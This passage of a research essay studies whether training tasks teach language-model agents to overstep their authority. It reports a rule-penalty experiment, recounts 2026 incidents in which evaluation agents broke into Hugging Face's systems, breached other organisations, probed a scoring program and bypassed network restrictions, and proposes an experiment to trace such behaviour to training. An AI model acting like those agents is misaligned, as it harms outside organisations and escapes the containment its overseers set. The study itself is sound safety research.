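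The effect of the penalty carried over to new tasks. On 32 unseen tasks where the required evidence changed during the work, agents trained with the penalty finished without breaking a rule in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for agents trained on task reward alone. Both groups completed all the real work, so the extra caution did not reduce how much they got done in this test. The agents also adapted when their instructions gave them wider permission. But the penalty only partly corrected agents that had already learned to break rules.

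This is the closest evidence that the choice of training tasks can make a language model agent overstep its authority. It concerns exploitation more than exploration, because the trained agents were using a shortcut that had already worked. The rules were also written down, and an agent that learns to obey written rules may not have learned to be careful when there are none.

### The incidents of 2026

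In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described the incident in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated separately and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation's scoring program worked, not stealing the answers. Shen describes the same agents as looking for solutions to their tasks.

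Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests, and attributed the breaches to misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). In September, an OpenAI agent got around network restrictions during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026).

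The developers responded partly by pausing some of their training. Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026). After the September incident, OpenAI stopped the affected run and announced a broader pause covering its most capable models whenever they used tools. The Associated Press linked that pause to earlier incidents that summer in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026).

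If METR is right about the motive, the Hugging Face attack was exploration in the ordinary sense, since the agents acted to get information, and it did harm. Faulty isolation explains how a test could reach a real company, but not why the agents would explore outside the test. It is unclear where they learned to do so. Earlier training tasks may have rewarded them for investigating their surroundings. They may also have picked up the habit from text, or failed to apply a limit that they respected elsewhere.

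The pauses don't settle this question either, because a developer may stop using an environment to keep accidents from reaching real systems, regardless of what the environment teaches the agent. The agents in an incident also have only one training history, so the incident can't show what the same model would have done after training on other tasks.

### Tracing an incident back to its training tasks

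To connect a model's exploration to its training tasks, a developer would have to train copies of the same model on different tasks and compare them. Each copy would get the same amount of training inside closed simulations. For one group, looking beyond the permitted area would sometimes reveal information that led to a higher score. For a second, it would reveal the same information, but the information would be useless. A third would train on the first group's tasks with a penalty for leaving the permitted area, and a fourth could ask a simulated supervisor for permission, which would slightly reduce its score.

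The test would use unfamiliar tools and new simulated systems. In some tasks, an unauthorised action would reveal how the scoring worked but could not raise the score. These tasks would help distinguish agents that investigate out of habit from agents that take shortcuts they can see will raise their score. In other tasks, the instructions would permit the same action, to check that a careful agent can still take it when allowed. The researchers would count unauthorised actions, questions and finished tasks, and would also test the model before training.

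Forty-eight attempts per group would be too few to reliably distinguish a violation rate of 1% from one of 3%. By a standard calculation, that takes about 760 independent attempts per group. Each group also needs several separate training runs, because Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that identical settings can produce one run that learns a habit everywhere and another that never learns it.

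If the first group oversteps much more often than the second, rewarding the search for information has made the agents bolder. If both groups overstep equally often, and no more than the untrained model, the habit probably came from text or earlier training. A developer investigating a real incident could run a smaller version of this experiment by taking a copy of the model saved before it trained in the suspect environments, retraining it without them, and repeating the evaluation in a simulation.
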